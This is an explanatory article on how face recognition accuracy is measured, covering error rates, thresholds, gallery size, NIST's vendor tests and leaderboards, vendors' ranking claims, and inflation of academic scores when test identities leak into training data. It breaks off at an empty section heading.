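# What a decade of face recognition audits teaches about trusting headline benchmark numbers

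## What does an accuracy figure for face recognition measure?

Face recognition software identifies a person, or checks that they are who they claim to be, from an image of their face. Research began in the mid-1960s, according to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), when Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues used a computer to compare the distances between facial landmarks that people had marked by hand on photographs. Today the software unlocks phones, checks travellers against their passports, detects people applying for a second driving licence under another name, and gives detectives possible names for a face on a security camera.

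Vendors and police forces often defend face recognition with an accuracy figure above 99%. Such figures can be true. The National Academies report that the leading algorithms of 2023 return the correct entry 99.9% of the time when searching a database of police mugshots of 12 million people. The meaning of an accuracy figure depends on what the testers counted, and out of what total.

### From a photograph to a score

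A face recognition algorithm has three parts. A detector finds the face in the image, straightens it, and shrinks it to a square, often 112 pixels on a side, which is too coarse to show skin pores or single hairs. A feature extractor turns the square into a list of numbers, which the industry calls a template. A comparator takes two templates and produces one number for how alike they are.

Most of the difficulty lies in the feature extractor, today a deep convolutional neural network. Its first layer combines the pixels, using weights, into a set of smaller images that hold coarse patterns. A non-linear function transforms these images, and later layers repeat the process with different weights until only the vector is left. Developers find the weights by training the network on photographs of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people. They want two pictures of the same person to produce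 similar vectors despite changes in light, pose, expression and age, and pictures of different people to produce dissimilar ones.

A common way to compare two templates is to scale each to length one, multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. The sum is the similarity score, which developers often rescale to lie between 0 and 1. For example, if templates had just two numbers each (real ones have hundreds), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (1.0, 0.0) would score 0.60. The score is not a probability, so 0.96 does not mean a 96% chance that the two faces belong to one person. Scores from different vendors' software are also not comparable.

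No two photographs of a face are identical, so somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the software reports a match. The field's international standard vocabulary, ISO/IEC (2022), defines a "match" as a decision based on that score. It uses "mated" for two images that really do come from the same person, which someone has to know from evidence other than the software. The trade site Biometric Update has noted that people in the industry have used "match" for both, which makes it easy to mistake the software's output for the truth.

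### Two error rates and one threshold

In one-to-one verification, which passport gates use, the software compares a new image with a stored one to decide whether they show the same person. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons of different people that it wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Both rates depend on the threshold, the similarity score required for a match.

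Suppose a tester runs twenty comparisons and gets these invented scores:

- Same person: 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.77, 0.72, 0.64, 0.52
- Different people: 0.71, 0.62, 0.55, 0.48, 0.41, 0.36, 0.30, 0.24, 0.18, 0.10

| Threshold | Same person, rejected (FNMR) | Different people, accepted (FMR) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
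| 0.60 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| 0.70 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| 0.75 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |

The software and its "accuracy" are the same in every row. At a threshold of 0.50, it lets in three out of ten strangers, while at 0.75 it lets in none but turns away three rightful holders.

The overall percentage also depends on the share of comparisons that are of the same person. If the threshold stays at 0.75 and the error rates don't change, but only ten of 1,000 comparisons are of the same person, the software gets 997 right. Its accuracy is then 99.7%, although it still fails to recognise three in ten of the people it should. A program that rejected every pair would be 99% accurate on the same comparisons.

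Much of the public evidence on these error rates comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which began its Face Recognition Vendor Test in 2000. NIST split the programme in 2023, as the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) explains, and the recognition tests are now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Patrick Grother, the NIST scientist in charge of the tests, said in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* that no single percentage can state an algorithm's accuracy. Which error matters more depends on the use. On a phone, a false non-match makes the owner try again, whereas a false match opens the phone to a stranger. In a search for a suspect, a false match can lead to a false accusation.

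Testers therefore plot the two error rates against each other as the threshold varies, or hold one fixed and report the other. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* shows how the second method produces the familiar percentages. The verification algorithms it counted as more than 99% accurate in NIST's 2023 results rejected fewer than 1% of same-person pairs at a threshold that held false matches to one in 100,000 or one in a million. Such a claim is meaningful only when it includes the operating point, meaning the threshold and other settings used for the measurement.

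Under the ISO/IEC definitions, FMR and FNMR cover only completed comparisons, so both exclude photographs in which the software finds no usable face. Testers can handle these photographs in different ways. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, tests algorithms for the British police. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) treats each such photograph as a search that returned nobody, which counts as an error if the person was in the database being searched.

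### Searching a gallery

One-to-many identification starts from a probe, the face in question, and compares it with a gallery of stored images. (For live cameras the gallery goes by the name of watchlist.) A search is mated if the person in the probe is in the gallery and non-mated if not, and each kind has its own measure:

- The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of mated searches that return the right person. The remainder is the false negative identification rate (FNIR), or miss rate.
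- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that return anybody above the threshold.

These rates depend on more than the threshold. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) writes the first as TPIR(N, R, T), where N is the number of people in the gallery, R is how far down the list of candidates the tester looks, and T is the threshold. TPIR(180000, 1, 0) is the hit rate for a gallery of 180,000 people when only the top candidate counts and there is no threshold.

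With the threshold at zero, the software sorts the gallery by similarity and returns the top 10 or 50 faces, whatever their scores. Suppose the probe shows a man who is not in the gallery, and the three nearest faces score 0.62, 0.58 and 0.55. The ranked list puts those three strangers at the top, while a search with a threshold of 0.75 correctly returns nobody. If he is in the gallery, but in an old photograph that scores only 0.64, still the highest of all, the ranked list puts him first but the thresholded search misses him.

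NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) pairs the ranked list with criminal investigations, where a human examiner is supposed to review every candidate. It pairs the high threshold with tasks such as watchlists, where most people searched are not on the list and the correct output is usually no candidates. A ranked list of fixed length always has a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 100%, because it returns candidates even when the person is not in the database, so ISO/IEC treats FPIR as meaningless for such systems.

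The 99.9% that the National Academies cite is the share of searches for people in the database (mated searches) that ranked the right person first, however weak the match score. It excludes searches for people who were not in the database (non-mated searches), and without a threshold every one of those would have returned a stranger. When NIST required that only one non-mated search in 1,000 produce a false positive, the best algorithm on a gallery of the same size missed 7.9% of the people who were in it.

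Tests that run only mated searches are called "closed-set" tests. NIST complains that too many academic benchmarks are closed-set, since real closed sets are rare. One of its few examples is a cruise ship, where every passenger is in the gallery. Police who have a photograph of an unknown suspect can't assume that the suspect is in the gallery they search.

### Why a tiny error rate grows in a large gallery

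A false match rate from a one-to-one test can look negligible and still be far too high for searching. Take a non-mated search of a gallery of N people. Each comparison has a probability FMR of producing a false match, and so a probability 1 − FMR of staying below the threshold. If the comparisons are independent of one another, the probability that all N stay below is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case the search returns at least one wrong person, so

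FPIR ≈ 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million and a gallery of one million, the probability that a search produces no false match is 0.999999 to the power of 1,000,000, or about 0.37, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is about 63%. Software that would wrongly accept one impostor in a million at a passport gate would, at the same threshold, name an innocent person in nearly two-thirds of searches for someone who is not on file. The rate would be 0.1% with a gallery of 1,000 and about 9.5% with 100,000.

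NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the same formula and a shortcut, N × FMR, which works when the FMR is much smaller than 1/N. In the million-person example, the shortcut gives 1, which is the average number of false matches per search. The FPIR is 63% rather than 100% because some searches return two or more strangers and about 37% return none.

The formula also shows how strict a search threshold has to be. For its 2019 test gallery of 26.1 million photographs of 12 million people, NIST calculated that an FPIR of 0.25% corresponded to a false match rate of roughly one in 10 billion comparisons.

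The formula is an approximation, and its weak point is the assumption that comparisons are independent, since every comparison in a search shares the same probe. If the probe is a blurred picture that resembles many people, false matches will cluster, with some searches returning many and others none. The true FPIR will then be lower than the formula gives for the same average FMR. For some people the risk is higher than the formula gives, because an identical twin in the gallery will often score above even a strict threshold. False match rates also differ by age, sex and country of birth, so NIST offers a longer formula that multiplies the number of gallery members in each group by the false match rate between that group and the person in the probe, then adds the products. Two galleries of equal size can therefore give the same person quite different odds of a false match.

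NIST adds that a significant minority of search algorithms do not work as N separate comparisons. Some of them adjust the highest stranger scores so that the FPIR stays constant as the gallery grows. The formula fails for these, and measuring their FPIR requires real searches of a real gallery. The broad pattern seems to hold for the rest. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that the scores of non-mated images rise as a gallery grows, because a strong lookalike becomes more likely, while the scores of mated images hardly change.

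### Stored images, staged trials and real use

The same error rate can come from very different tests. ISO/IEC distinguishes three.

A technology evaluation runs one or more algorithms on a stored collection of images. It is easy to repeat, gives every vendor the same task, and can supply enough comparisons to measure very rare errors. NIST's tests are technology evaluations. Developers send in compiled software, and NIST runs it on images, most of which it withholds from them. NPL's 2025 test of the algorithm used in the UK's Police National Database is another example.

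A scenario evaluation tests a complete system, including the camera, in a simulated application with recruited volunteers. The US Department of Homeland Security runs such trials. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, 575 volunteers in a 2022 trial walked in groups of two and four past four camera systems, whose pictures went to ten matching algorithms. For groups of two, the best system identified 97.4% of people and the worst 64.4%. The organisers traced about 97% of the errors to the cameras and 3% to the algorithms, so testing the same algorithms on good stored photographs would have missed nearly all of those errors.

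An operational evaluation measures a system where it is used, on the people who pass through. It comes closest to measuring what a buyer or a citizen wants to know, but it is the hardest kind to do well. To count misses, testers must know who was there. In a staged trial they have a list of the volunteers, but on a street nobody knows how many wanted people walked by unnoticed unless the testers send some through on purpose. Police can more easily work out what share of alerts were wrong, but this differs from an FPIR, which is a share of faces scanned.

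Operational test results are also scarce. The Bipartisan Policy Center found in 2023 that no independent body was running and publishing operational tests across a range of settings, and that vendors and their customers often kept their own results private. For all three types of test, ISO/IEC's standard excludes error rates for people who deliberately try to defeat the system.

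## How much has face recognition improved on NIST's tests?

In the mid-2010s, the best-known accuracy figures in face recognition came from an academic test, not from NIST. In 2007, researchers at the University of Massachusetts had released Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of news photographs of well-known people. Its standard test asks software to decide whether the two photographs in each of 6,000 pairs show the same person. Facebook's DeepFace scored 97.35% in 2014, just short of the 97.53% that people achieved on cropped versions of the photographs. Google's FaceNet reached 99.63% in 2015.

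Both are scores for one-to-one verification at a lenient threshold. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, NIST's report on its 2018 search tests, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) called this task easy because its metric reflects a threshold at which false matches and false non-matches are equally common. If FaceNet made both errors equally often, it accepted about one pair of strangers in 270. At that threshold, a search of a million-person gallery would return about 3,700 strangers.

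MegaFace, which a University of Washington team published in 2016, turned the task into a search. The team hid the right photograph among up to a million "distractors", pictures of other people, and counted how often the software ranked it first. Systems that had all scored above 95% on Labeled Faces in the Wild scored from about 35% to 75%. This rank-one hit rate was MegaFace's main measure, but Grother and colleagues pointed out that checking for duplicate driving licences or running background checks needs a strict threshold instead. Both academic collections were also public, so test photographs could end up in training data.

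### How NIST runs the tests

Developers send NIST their algorithms as compiled libraries, which hide the inner workings and follow a programming interface that NIST specifies. Entry is free and open to organisations worldwide. NIST staff run each library on their own computers. They know who is in each picture, so they can count the errors, which they publish under the developer's name. The main collection in 2018 held 26.6 million photographs, mostly police mugshots, of 12.3 million people.

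This arrangement blocks several ways of inflating a score. Developers can't train on the test photographs, because NIST withholds them. One smaller set comes from the internet, and NIST concedes that it is not truly secret, though developers don't know which pictures are in it. A company that tests its own product can try ten sets of images and advertise the best result, but NIST chooses the images and publishes the bad results too. Developers can't adjust their software once the searches begin. NIST also sets the threshold, so a developer can't lower its miss rate by choosing a lenient one. Trial and error is slow, because NIST (2021) allowed each developer one submission every four months.

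The test design leaves some room for flattering results. Developers submit research prototypes, which may differ from what their customers run. They can also trade speed for accuracy. NIST found that one NEC algorithm prepared templates much faster than another but missed twenty times as many people, so a rank applies to one version of the software and not to the vendor. The entrants are also not a representative sample of the market, because companies choose whether to enter, and since 2019 they have had to show high accuracy in one-to-one tests before NIST will run their search software. NIST set a new minimum accuracy for entrants in October 2026, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* for the trade site Biometric Update.

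### What changed between 2010 and 2018

Progress was slow at first. NIST announced in a June 2014 news release, *Performance of Facial Recognition Software Continues to Improve*, that accuracy had improved by up to 30% since 2010. The 30% was a cut in errors. One organisation had reduced its error rate from 8.9% to 6.4% on a gallery of 1.6 million faces, which raised its share of correct searches from 91.1% to 93.6%. Only four groups had entered both tests, and their errors fell by between 10% and almost 30%.

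In 2018 NIST repeated the 2013 mugshot test exactly, with the same gallery size and the same measures. Grother and colleagues reported these miss rates for the most accurate algorithms:

| What counted as a miss, among 1.6 million people | October 2013 | June 2018 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% | 19-fold |
| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% | 18-fold |
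| Right person below a threshold that held FPIR to 0.1% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 6-fold |

NIST summarized these results as "a factor of 20 fewer misses", which is right for ranked lists. For searches with a strict threshold, misses fell by a factor of about six. That is still a very large improvement in under five years, and at least 28 developers now beat the best algorithm of 2013.

NIST attributes the gains to deep convolutional neural networks, which almost entirely replaced the older methods. Grother (2026) illustrated the change in a June talk, *Face Recognition*, with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2014 failed to match them, giving a score that 48% of photograph pairs showing two different people would equal or exceed. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than one in two million such pairs would reach. One example proves little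 by itself, but it fits the pattern in the full tests.

When a gallery of 12 million people held only the most recent photograph of each person, the best algorithm of June 2018 failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of mated searches. When the gallery held all of each person's photographs, 26.1 million in total, the same algorithm failed in 0.19%. So even a report that gives the gallery size may omit a choice that more than halves the error rate.

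Software that arrived a few months later cut the rate from 0.45% to 0.31%. Many of the remaining failures were faults in the test. Some probes showed an object instead of a face, some showed a person in profile, and some had the wrong name because of a clerical mistake. When NIST removed the known cases, the rate fell to 0.13%. It kept the failures that a police system would encounter, such as those caused by aging, bruises, bandages, or a second face printed on a T-shirt.

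The industry's average results were much worse than its best. In a given test, Grother and colleagues found error rates from a few tenths of one percent to more than 50%, and they advised against deploying some developers' algorithms. The ranking of the top algorithms also depended on the measure. Microsoft's algorithm had the lowest miss rate on ranked lists from the 12-million-person gallery. But when NIST limited false positives to one in 1,000 searches for people who weren't in the gallery, Microsoft's algorithm missed 15.8% of the people who were, while an algorithm from the developer SIAT missed 10.7%.

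### From 2021 to 2026

Later results continued the trend. ID Tech Wire, a trade publication, reported that software from the French company IDEMIA led NIST's search results in spring 2021. The software missed 0.16% of people in a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots, with the false positive identification rate at 0.3%. That miss rate is a tenth of the 1.6% from 2018, but part of the improvement must come from the newer test allowing three times as many false positives.

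IDEMIA's own figures from the same year show how comparing accuracy at different false positive rates can mislead. On a gallery of 1.6 million visa and border photographs, its spring accuracy was 99.65%, again at a false positive rate of 0.3%. By August the company was advertising 99.5% on the same kind of gallery, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia’s facial recognition accuracy confirmed as solution maintains top ranking*. The August figure allowed false positives in only 0.1% of searches, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that the software got worse.

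The psychologists Ritchie and Gray report in *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate* that in early 2026, the top 16 algorithms on NIST's leaderboard each missed fewer than 1% of people, with false positives held at 0.3%. They don't say which photographs were used or how large the gallery was, so the figure can't be compared directly with those from 2018 or 2021. Still, it suggests that very low miss rates at a controlled false positive rate, once rare, are now common among the leading algorithms.

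NIST's one-to-one results are also close together. In March 2026, the newcomer Iris ID placed 112th in its best category, which compared border photographs with other border photographs. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1*, the company's software wrongly rejected 1.08% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of one in a million. The gap between first place and 112th was therefore at most 1.08 percentage points. That could still matter at a busy border, where 1.08% of a million travellers is 10,800 people, but many buyers would hardly notice it. Singal (2026) reported in August, in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, that the search results have been converging too.

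### How so many vendors come first

NIST doesn't publish one overall ranking. Its search leaderboard has seven tabs (NIST, *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, 2025). Some cover ranked lists, some cover searches with a strict threshold, and others cover speed, memory use and differences between groups of people. The accuracy results have a separate column for each kind of photograph and gallery.

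Many companies can therefore rank first on some part of NIST's test. In one update from February 2023, Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* listed four winners across eight columns. IDEMIA led on the gallery of 12 million mugshots, CloudWalk on four other columns, SenseTime on two and NEC on one. The article also said that IDEMIA had correctly matched 99.88% "of 12 million faces", but the 12 million are the people in the gallery, and the percentage refers to the searches.

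In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in "most of the tested scenarios", including every type of mugshot identification and searches of visa photographs against border photographs. This is a broader claim than ranking first on a single test, and the mugshot tests include the 12-million-person gallery. But the announcement gives no error rate or false positive setting. The only progress it reports is a drop of more than 40% in errors on the visa and border test since the company's 2025 submission. A 40% drop could be from 5% to 3% or from 0.5% to 0.3%.

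IDEMIA went further than NIST does in two other statements in the announcement. It described the benchmark as a test of "real-world scenarios", although NIST runs it on stored photographs, with no cameras, travellers or officers. It also cited a "top tier" result for fairness in false positives as a reason for users to be confident that they comply with demanding AI regulations. NIST warns that the false positive results for each group depend on who is in the gallery used for the test and do not generalise to the many other galleries that customers might search.

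In September 2025, the Denver company ROC, formerly Rank One Computing, called itself the "#1 Western vendor" for one-to-one verification of visa and border photographs, and in the same passage put itself third in the world. It also claimed first place among Western vendors for ranked-list searches of 1.6 million people, and second for searches with a threshold. Counting only Western vendors removes strong rivals, since CloudWalk and SenseTime, which led six of the eight columns in 2023, are both Chinese. That may be the right comparison for an American agency that won't buy Chinese software, but it is a poor guide to which algorithm is the most accurate.

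ROC had made a similar claim in March 2025, when it announced that it ranked first for law enforcement, border security and travel. Biometric Update's *ROC biometrics post ‘best in the West’ accuracy on latest NIST FRTE* reported that it was second among Western providers on average error across all of NIST's search benchmarks. In the worldwide one-to-one results of March 2026, a newer ROC algorithm had excellent results, placing between fourth and 14th of more than 350 algorithms, depending on the column.

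A developer can also hold first place only briefly. Singal (2026) reported in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose up the same search leaderboard about a month after IDEMIA's announcement.

### Is the software better than people?

Defenders of face recognition argue that critics hold it to a standard that people do not meet. Ritchie and Gray cite two standard tests in which people decide whether two faces shown side by side belong to the same person. Error rates were as high as 32.5% in one and 34% in the other. They contrast these with the leading algorithms' miss rates of under 1%, and argue that the public's knowledge of the technology has not kept up with its accuracy.

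Untrained people are poor at matching unfamiliar faces, and no person could search 12 million photographs by eye. But the human volunteers' results can't be compared directly with those of NIST's algorithms, because the two groups did different tasks with different photographs, and the difficulty of the photographs strongly affects both sets of results. To find out how much better the software is, testers would have to give people and algorithms the same pairs of photographs. The human error rates also weaken a common assurance about police searches, that a person checks the software's candidates.

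### What NIST leaves to the buyer

The evidence that the best algorithms have improved is strong, because an independent laboratory repeated the same test on secret images and many competing developers made gains. The rankings are also good evidence of which prototype does best on a given kind of photograph at a given setting. In his 2026 talk, Grother similarly describes the benchmarks as measures of absolute and relative performance, not as certification or procurement.

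In his summary, he also said that a face search will succeed "100% of the time" if the algorithm is recent and among the leaders, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality problems are limited. He made exceptions for twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks, differences between groups and the details of the application. NIST's main search tests don't cover much of this. Grother and colleagues excluded live systems such as automated border gates, the accuracy of human examiners, and recognition of people in video from the 2018 evaluation.

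A buyer can check the first condition by asking which version of the software is installed and when its developer made it. NIST has urged customers to do so since 2018, and Grother still lists old algorithms as a risk. A police force that runs software from 2014 can't expect the error rates of 2026, even if the same developer now ranks first.

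## How do leaked and undersized test sets inflate academic scores?

NIST keeps its test photographs private, but most academic researchers train and test their software on public collections. The people in a test may therefore also be in the training data, in which case the score partly reflects faces the software has already learned. Researchers call this contamination, and it affects tests of language models too. Public test sets can also contain too few people to measure the very low error rates that papers report.

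### How celebrities get into both sets

Developers need many photographs of each person, and a reliable name for each photograph, to train a face recognition network. The web supplies both for celebrities. *MS-Celeb-1M* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) listed the million people whom the web mentions most often and released about 10 million photographs of the top 100,000. Other researchers produced cleaned versions of this training set, including MS1MV2 and MS1MV3. *WebFace260M* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reused the million names, added three million from the film database IMDB, and downloaded photographs through Google's image search. Its cleaned version, WebFace42M, has 42 million photographs of two million people.

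Test sets such as Labeled Faces in the Wild draw on the same famous people. IJB-C, a harder test set, contains photographs and video of 3,531 "celebrities and Internet personalities", according to NIST. Its designers tried to avoid people from earlier collections such as VGG-Face, but they couldn't stop anyone from collecting images of the same celebrities later.

In *Contamination at the Operating Point* (November 2026), Dai, Taha and colleagues found evidence that celebrity lists cause the overlap. They searched WebFace42M for the people in five test sets of masked faces. In two sets made from web photographs of Chinese celebrities, their detector flagged 60% and 49% of the people as present. In the other three, where researchers had taken the photographs themselves, it flagged three of 1,522 people.

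### A small effect on plain accuracy

*Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2020) tested an open-source model, ArcFace, on 1,000 people from its training data and 1,000 others. The model had to find each person among more than a million photographs of other people. It ranked the right person first in 79.7% of searches for people it had trained on and 75.7% of searches for the rest. The gap was 6.8 points for women but only 1.2 for men. Because the two groups contained different people, some of the gap may reflect harder photographs rather than training.

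In *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem by retraining the models. They first used software to find the two closest photographs in the training set, MS1MV2, for each of 12,000 test photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. Human annotators then judged all 24,000 pairs. They found 2,009 of the test's people in MS1MV2, which they report as 46.93%. That percentage implies a total of about 4,280 people, presumably those in the standard test pairs, since the whole collection has 5,749. Only 384 of the test photographs had a duplicate or near-duplicate in MS1MV2, so most of the overlap came from different photographs of the same people.

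Wu and colleagues then trained six recognition methods on two versions of MS1MV2, one without the people they had found in the test and one that kept those people but dropped the same number of training entries at random. They tested the models on the original photographs and on four harder variants, such as one with artificial masks. Training on people who were also in the test raised accuracy by 0.04 points on the original test and by up to 1.01 points on the variants.

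They present these figures as averages over six methods, but the "average" row in their table almost exactly repeats the results for one method, CosFace. Averaging all six gives a rise of less than 0.01 points on the original test and 1.02 points on the hardest variant. The conclusion still holds that the bias is tiny on an easy test and about one point on a hard one. But even a small bias can affect a ranking, because the six methods differed by only 0.17 points in average accuracy when Wu and colleagues trained them on the full set.

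### Finding the overlap in IJB-C

Plain accuracy on these tests uses a lenient threshold. Dai and colleagues asked how contamination affects results at the strict thresholds that real systems use, where the false match rate (FMR) may be one in a million.

They began by checking whether WebFace42M still contained people from IJB-C. According to *Masked Face Recognition Challenge* (2021), the dataset's makers had tried to remove these people by comparing each person's average template with those in popular test sets, including IJB-C, and dropping anyone who scored above 0.7. But a fixed cut-off has an unknown error rate, and the best match among two million people can score quite high even when the right person is absent.

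Dai and colleagues therefore measured how high such wrong matches score. They took 4,000 people from WebFace42M and searched for each one with that person's own entry hidden, so every best match should have been a stranger. Only 0.1% of these matches scored above 0.5208, so they used that as the cut-off. The detector was a model trained on a different collection, Glint360K, because a model trained on WebFace42M would give high scores to the people it was trained on.

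This detector flagged 510 of the 3,567 entries in IJB-C, or 14.3%. The 3,567 entries include 36 stray ones beyond the official 3,531 people. Of the 510 flagged entries, 148 scored above 0.7, so the published clean-up should have removed them.

One annotator then reviewed 100 of the flagged people. In 42 cases the training photograph was unusable, often because it was blank or badly blurred. The annotator confirmed 40 of the other 58 as the same person. Dai and colleagues weighted these results for how they had drawn the sample and put the confirmation rate at 69.2%, which implies that about 9.9% of IJB-C's people are in WebFace42M. Counting every unusable case as a false flag would lower the 9.9% estimate to about 7%, and counting them all as correct would raise it to about 11%.

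The review also shows that the calibration did not carry over well to IJB-C. At a false-flag rate of 0.1%, the detector should have wrongly flagged about four people, but the review confirmed only 69.2% of its flags, which implies that about 157 people were wrongly flagged. Corrupted training photographs probably account for many of these errors, since about a third of all flags pointed to a training image with no discernible face.

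### How much strict error rates change

Dai and colleagues measured the effect of leakage on MS1MV3 rather than IJB-C. MS1MV3 is normally a training set, but they used it to test a model they had trained on WebFace42M. Their detector flagged 88.6% of the 93,431 people in MS1MV3 as also present in WebFace42M. Removing those people and merging entries that seemed to show one person under two names left 10,102 people. They used the same model throughout.

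The table shows how often it failed to match two photographs of the same person, the false non-match rate (FNMR).

| FMR | Everyone | Remaining people, old threshold | Remaining people, new threshold | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | 0.46% | 1.53% | 1.65% | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | 0.71% | 2.40% | 4.49% | 6.3 times |
| 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) | 1.38% | 4.72% | 19.14% | 13.9 times |

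Neither the smaller number of people nor the merging of duplicate entries explains the rise. When Dai and colleagues drew 20 random groups of the same size from the full set, the FNMR at one in a million stayed between 1.24% and 1.87%. Merging duplicates alone lowered the FNMR slightly, from 1.38% to 1.24%.

The contamination also distorted a comparison between models. At a false match rate of one in a million, a public model's false non-match rate was 3.2 times that of the paper's own model on the full set, but 1.5 times on the remaining people.

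### Why familiar faces lower the threshold

Training pushes the templates of different people apart, but only for people in the training data. In *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition*, Öztürk and Marcel (2026) trained 180 models and found that templates of the same person also cluster differently if that person was in the training data. The difference shrank as the training data included more people.

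Most pairs of strangers get low scores whether or not the model has seen them before. In the MS1MV3 test, one pair in 1,000 scored above 0.149 among the flagged people and above 0.150 among the rest. The two groups differed in their rare lookalikes. One pair in a million scored above 0.31 among the flagged people and above 0.53 among the rest.

Those rare pairs determine a strict threshold. For an FMR of one in a million, the threshold was 0.34 for the full set and 0.53 for the remaining people. At 0.34, more same-person pairs pass, so the measured FNMR is lower. But a system that used 0.34 on people outside its training data would accept more than one stranger pair in a million.

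The table separates this threshold effect from the rest of the increase in FNMR. At a false match rate of one in a million, keeping the old threshold but testing only the remaining people multiplied the FNMR by 3.4, from 1.38% to 4.72%, because the model was also worse at matching two photographs of these people. Switching to the threshold these people required multiplied it by another 4.1, to 19.14%. At one in 10,000, the new threshold added only 8%. This helps explain why Wu and colleagues found so little bias in plain accuracy, which hardly depends on the rarest lookalikes.

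### How far the 13.9-fold rise can be trusted

Multiplying published IJB-C error rates by 13.9 would be wrong because the detector flagged nearly nine-tenths of the people in the MS1MV3 test, while the estimated overlap in IJB-C is about a tenth. Dai and colleagues also studied only models trained on WebFace data.

The remaining people may also have been more difficult to recognise. The random groups rule out an effect of group size, but not this possibility. The detector is more likely to miss someone whose photographs are poor, so removing the people it flagged may leave a group with worse photographs. Retraining the model without the flagged people, as Wu and colleagues did, would help to separate this explanation from the effect of having trained on them. Dai and colleagues did not retrain the model, and they describe their result as a bias in reported scores rather than a causal effect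 of training.

Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of photographs can change a score, even with no known contamination. They built a test of 150,000 people from WebFace42M, excluding everyone their detectors had found in MS1MV3, and used it to test a model trained on MS1MV3. The FNMR at one in a million was 0.85% with the first four photographs in each person's file, which tended to look more alike, and about 22 times higher, at 18.5%, with four random photographs per person.

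The detector also has a weakness, because Dai and colleagues assumed that its training set, Glint360K, was separate from WebFace42M. Glint360K derives from MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, and their audit found most of another version of MS-Celeb-1M inside WebFace42M. Other groups may struggle to check the audit, because the official site no longer distributes WebFace42M.

There is strong evidence that testing a model on people who were also in its training data can greatly inflate its scores at strict thresholds, and that the inflation grows as the threshold rises. The amount of inflation on any other test is uncertain.

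### Too few strangers to measure rare errors

As in a gallery search, the expected number of false matches in a test is the number of stranger comparisons times the FMR. If the expected number is very small, the result depends largely on luck. *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets* (Fallahi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard test on Labeled Faces in the Wild has only 3,000 stranger pairs. At an FMR of one in a million, a tester would expect 0.003 false matches, so seeing none would be almost no evidence that a system achieves that rate.

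One rule of thumb, the rule of 30, requires a test to produce at least 30 errors. The looser rule of ten, common in computer vision, requires at least ten. If the errors are independent, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±36% of the estimated error rate with 30 errors and ±62% with ten.

IJB-C's official test has 15,638,932 stranger comparisons, which would give 15.6 false matches at one in a million and satisfy the rule of ten. But many of these comparisons involve the same two people in different images. The number of distinct pairs among 3,531 people is

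3,531 × 3,530 ÷ 2 = 6,232,215

so a tester who counts each pair once should expect only 6.2 false matches. Ten would require at least 10 million pairs, and therefore 4,473 people, since 4,473 × 4,472 ÷ 2 is just over 10 million. The rule of 30 would require 7,747 people.

Even distinct pairs are not fully independent, because each person appears in thousands of them. A woman who resembles many others can cause several false matches at once, and an algorithm would score much better on a test without her. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) simulated two equally accurate algorithms and showed that some common methods of calculating the margin of error could make one look worse because they ignore this overlap. Ignoring it can also make thresholds unsafe. *Identities, Not Pairs* (Khazem, 2026) found in tests that thresholds set from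 pairs that shared people accepted up to 2.87 times as many strangers as intended.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent comparisons that would give the same uncertainty. Dai and colleagues estimated it for IJB-C by repeatedly resampling its people and measuring how much the FMR varied. At an FMR of one in a million, the test was equivalent to about 2.7 million independent comparisons, which would produce about 2.7 false matches, too few for either rule. At one in 100,000 it meets the rule of ten but not the rule of 30, and at one in 10,000 it meets both.

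Removing contaminated people makes the shortage worse. Without the flagged people, IJB-C has about 3,050 left, who form only 4.7 million pairs.

### What secret test images prevent

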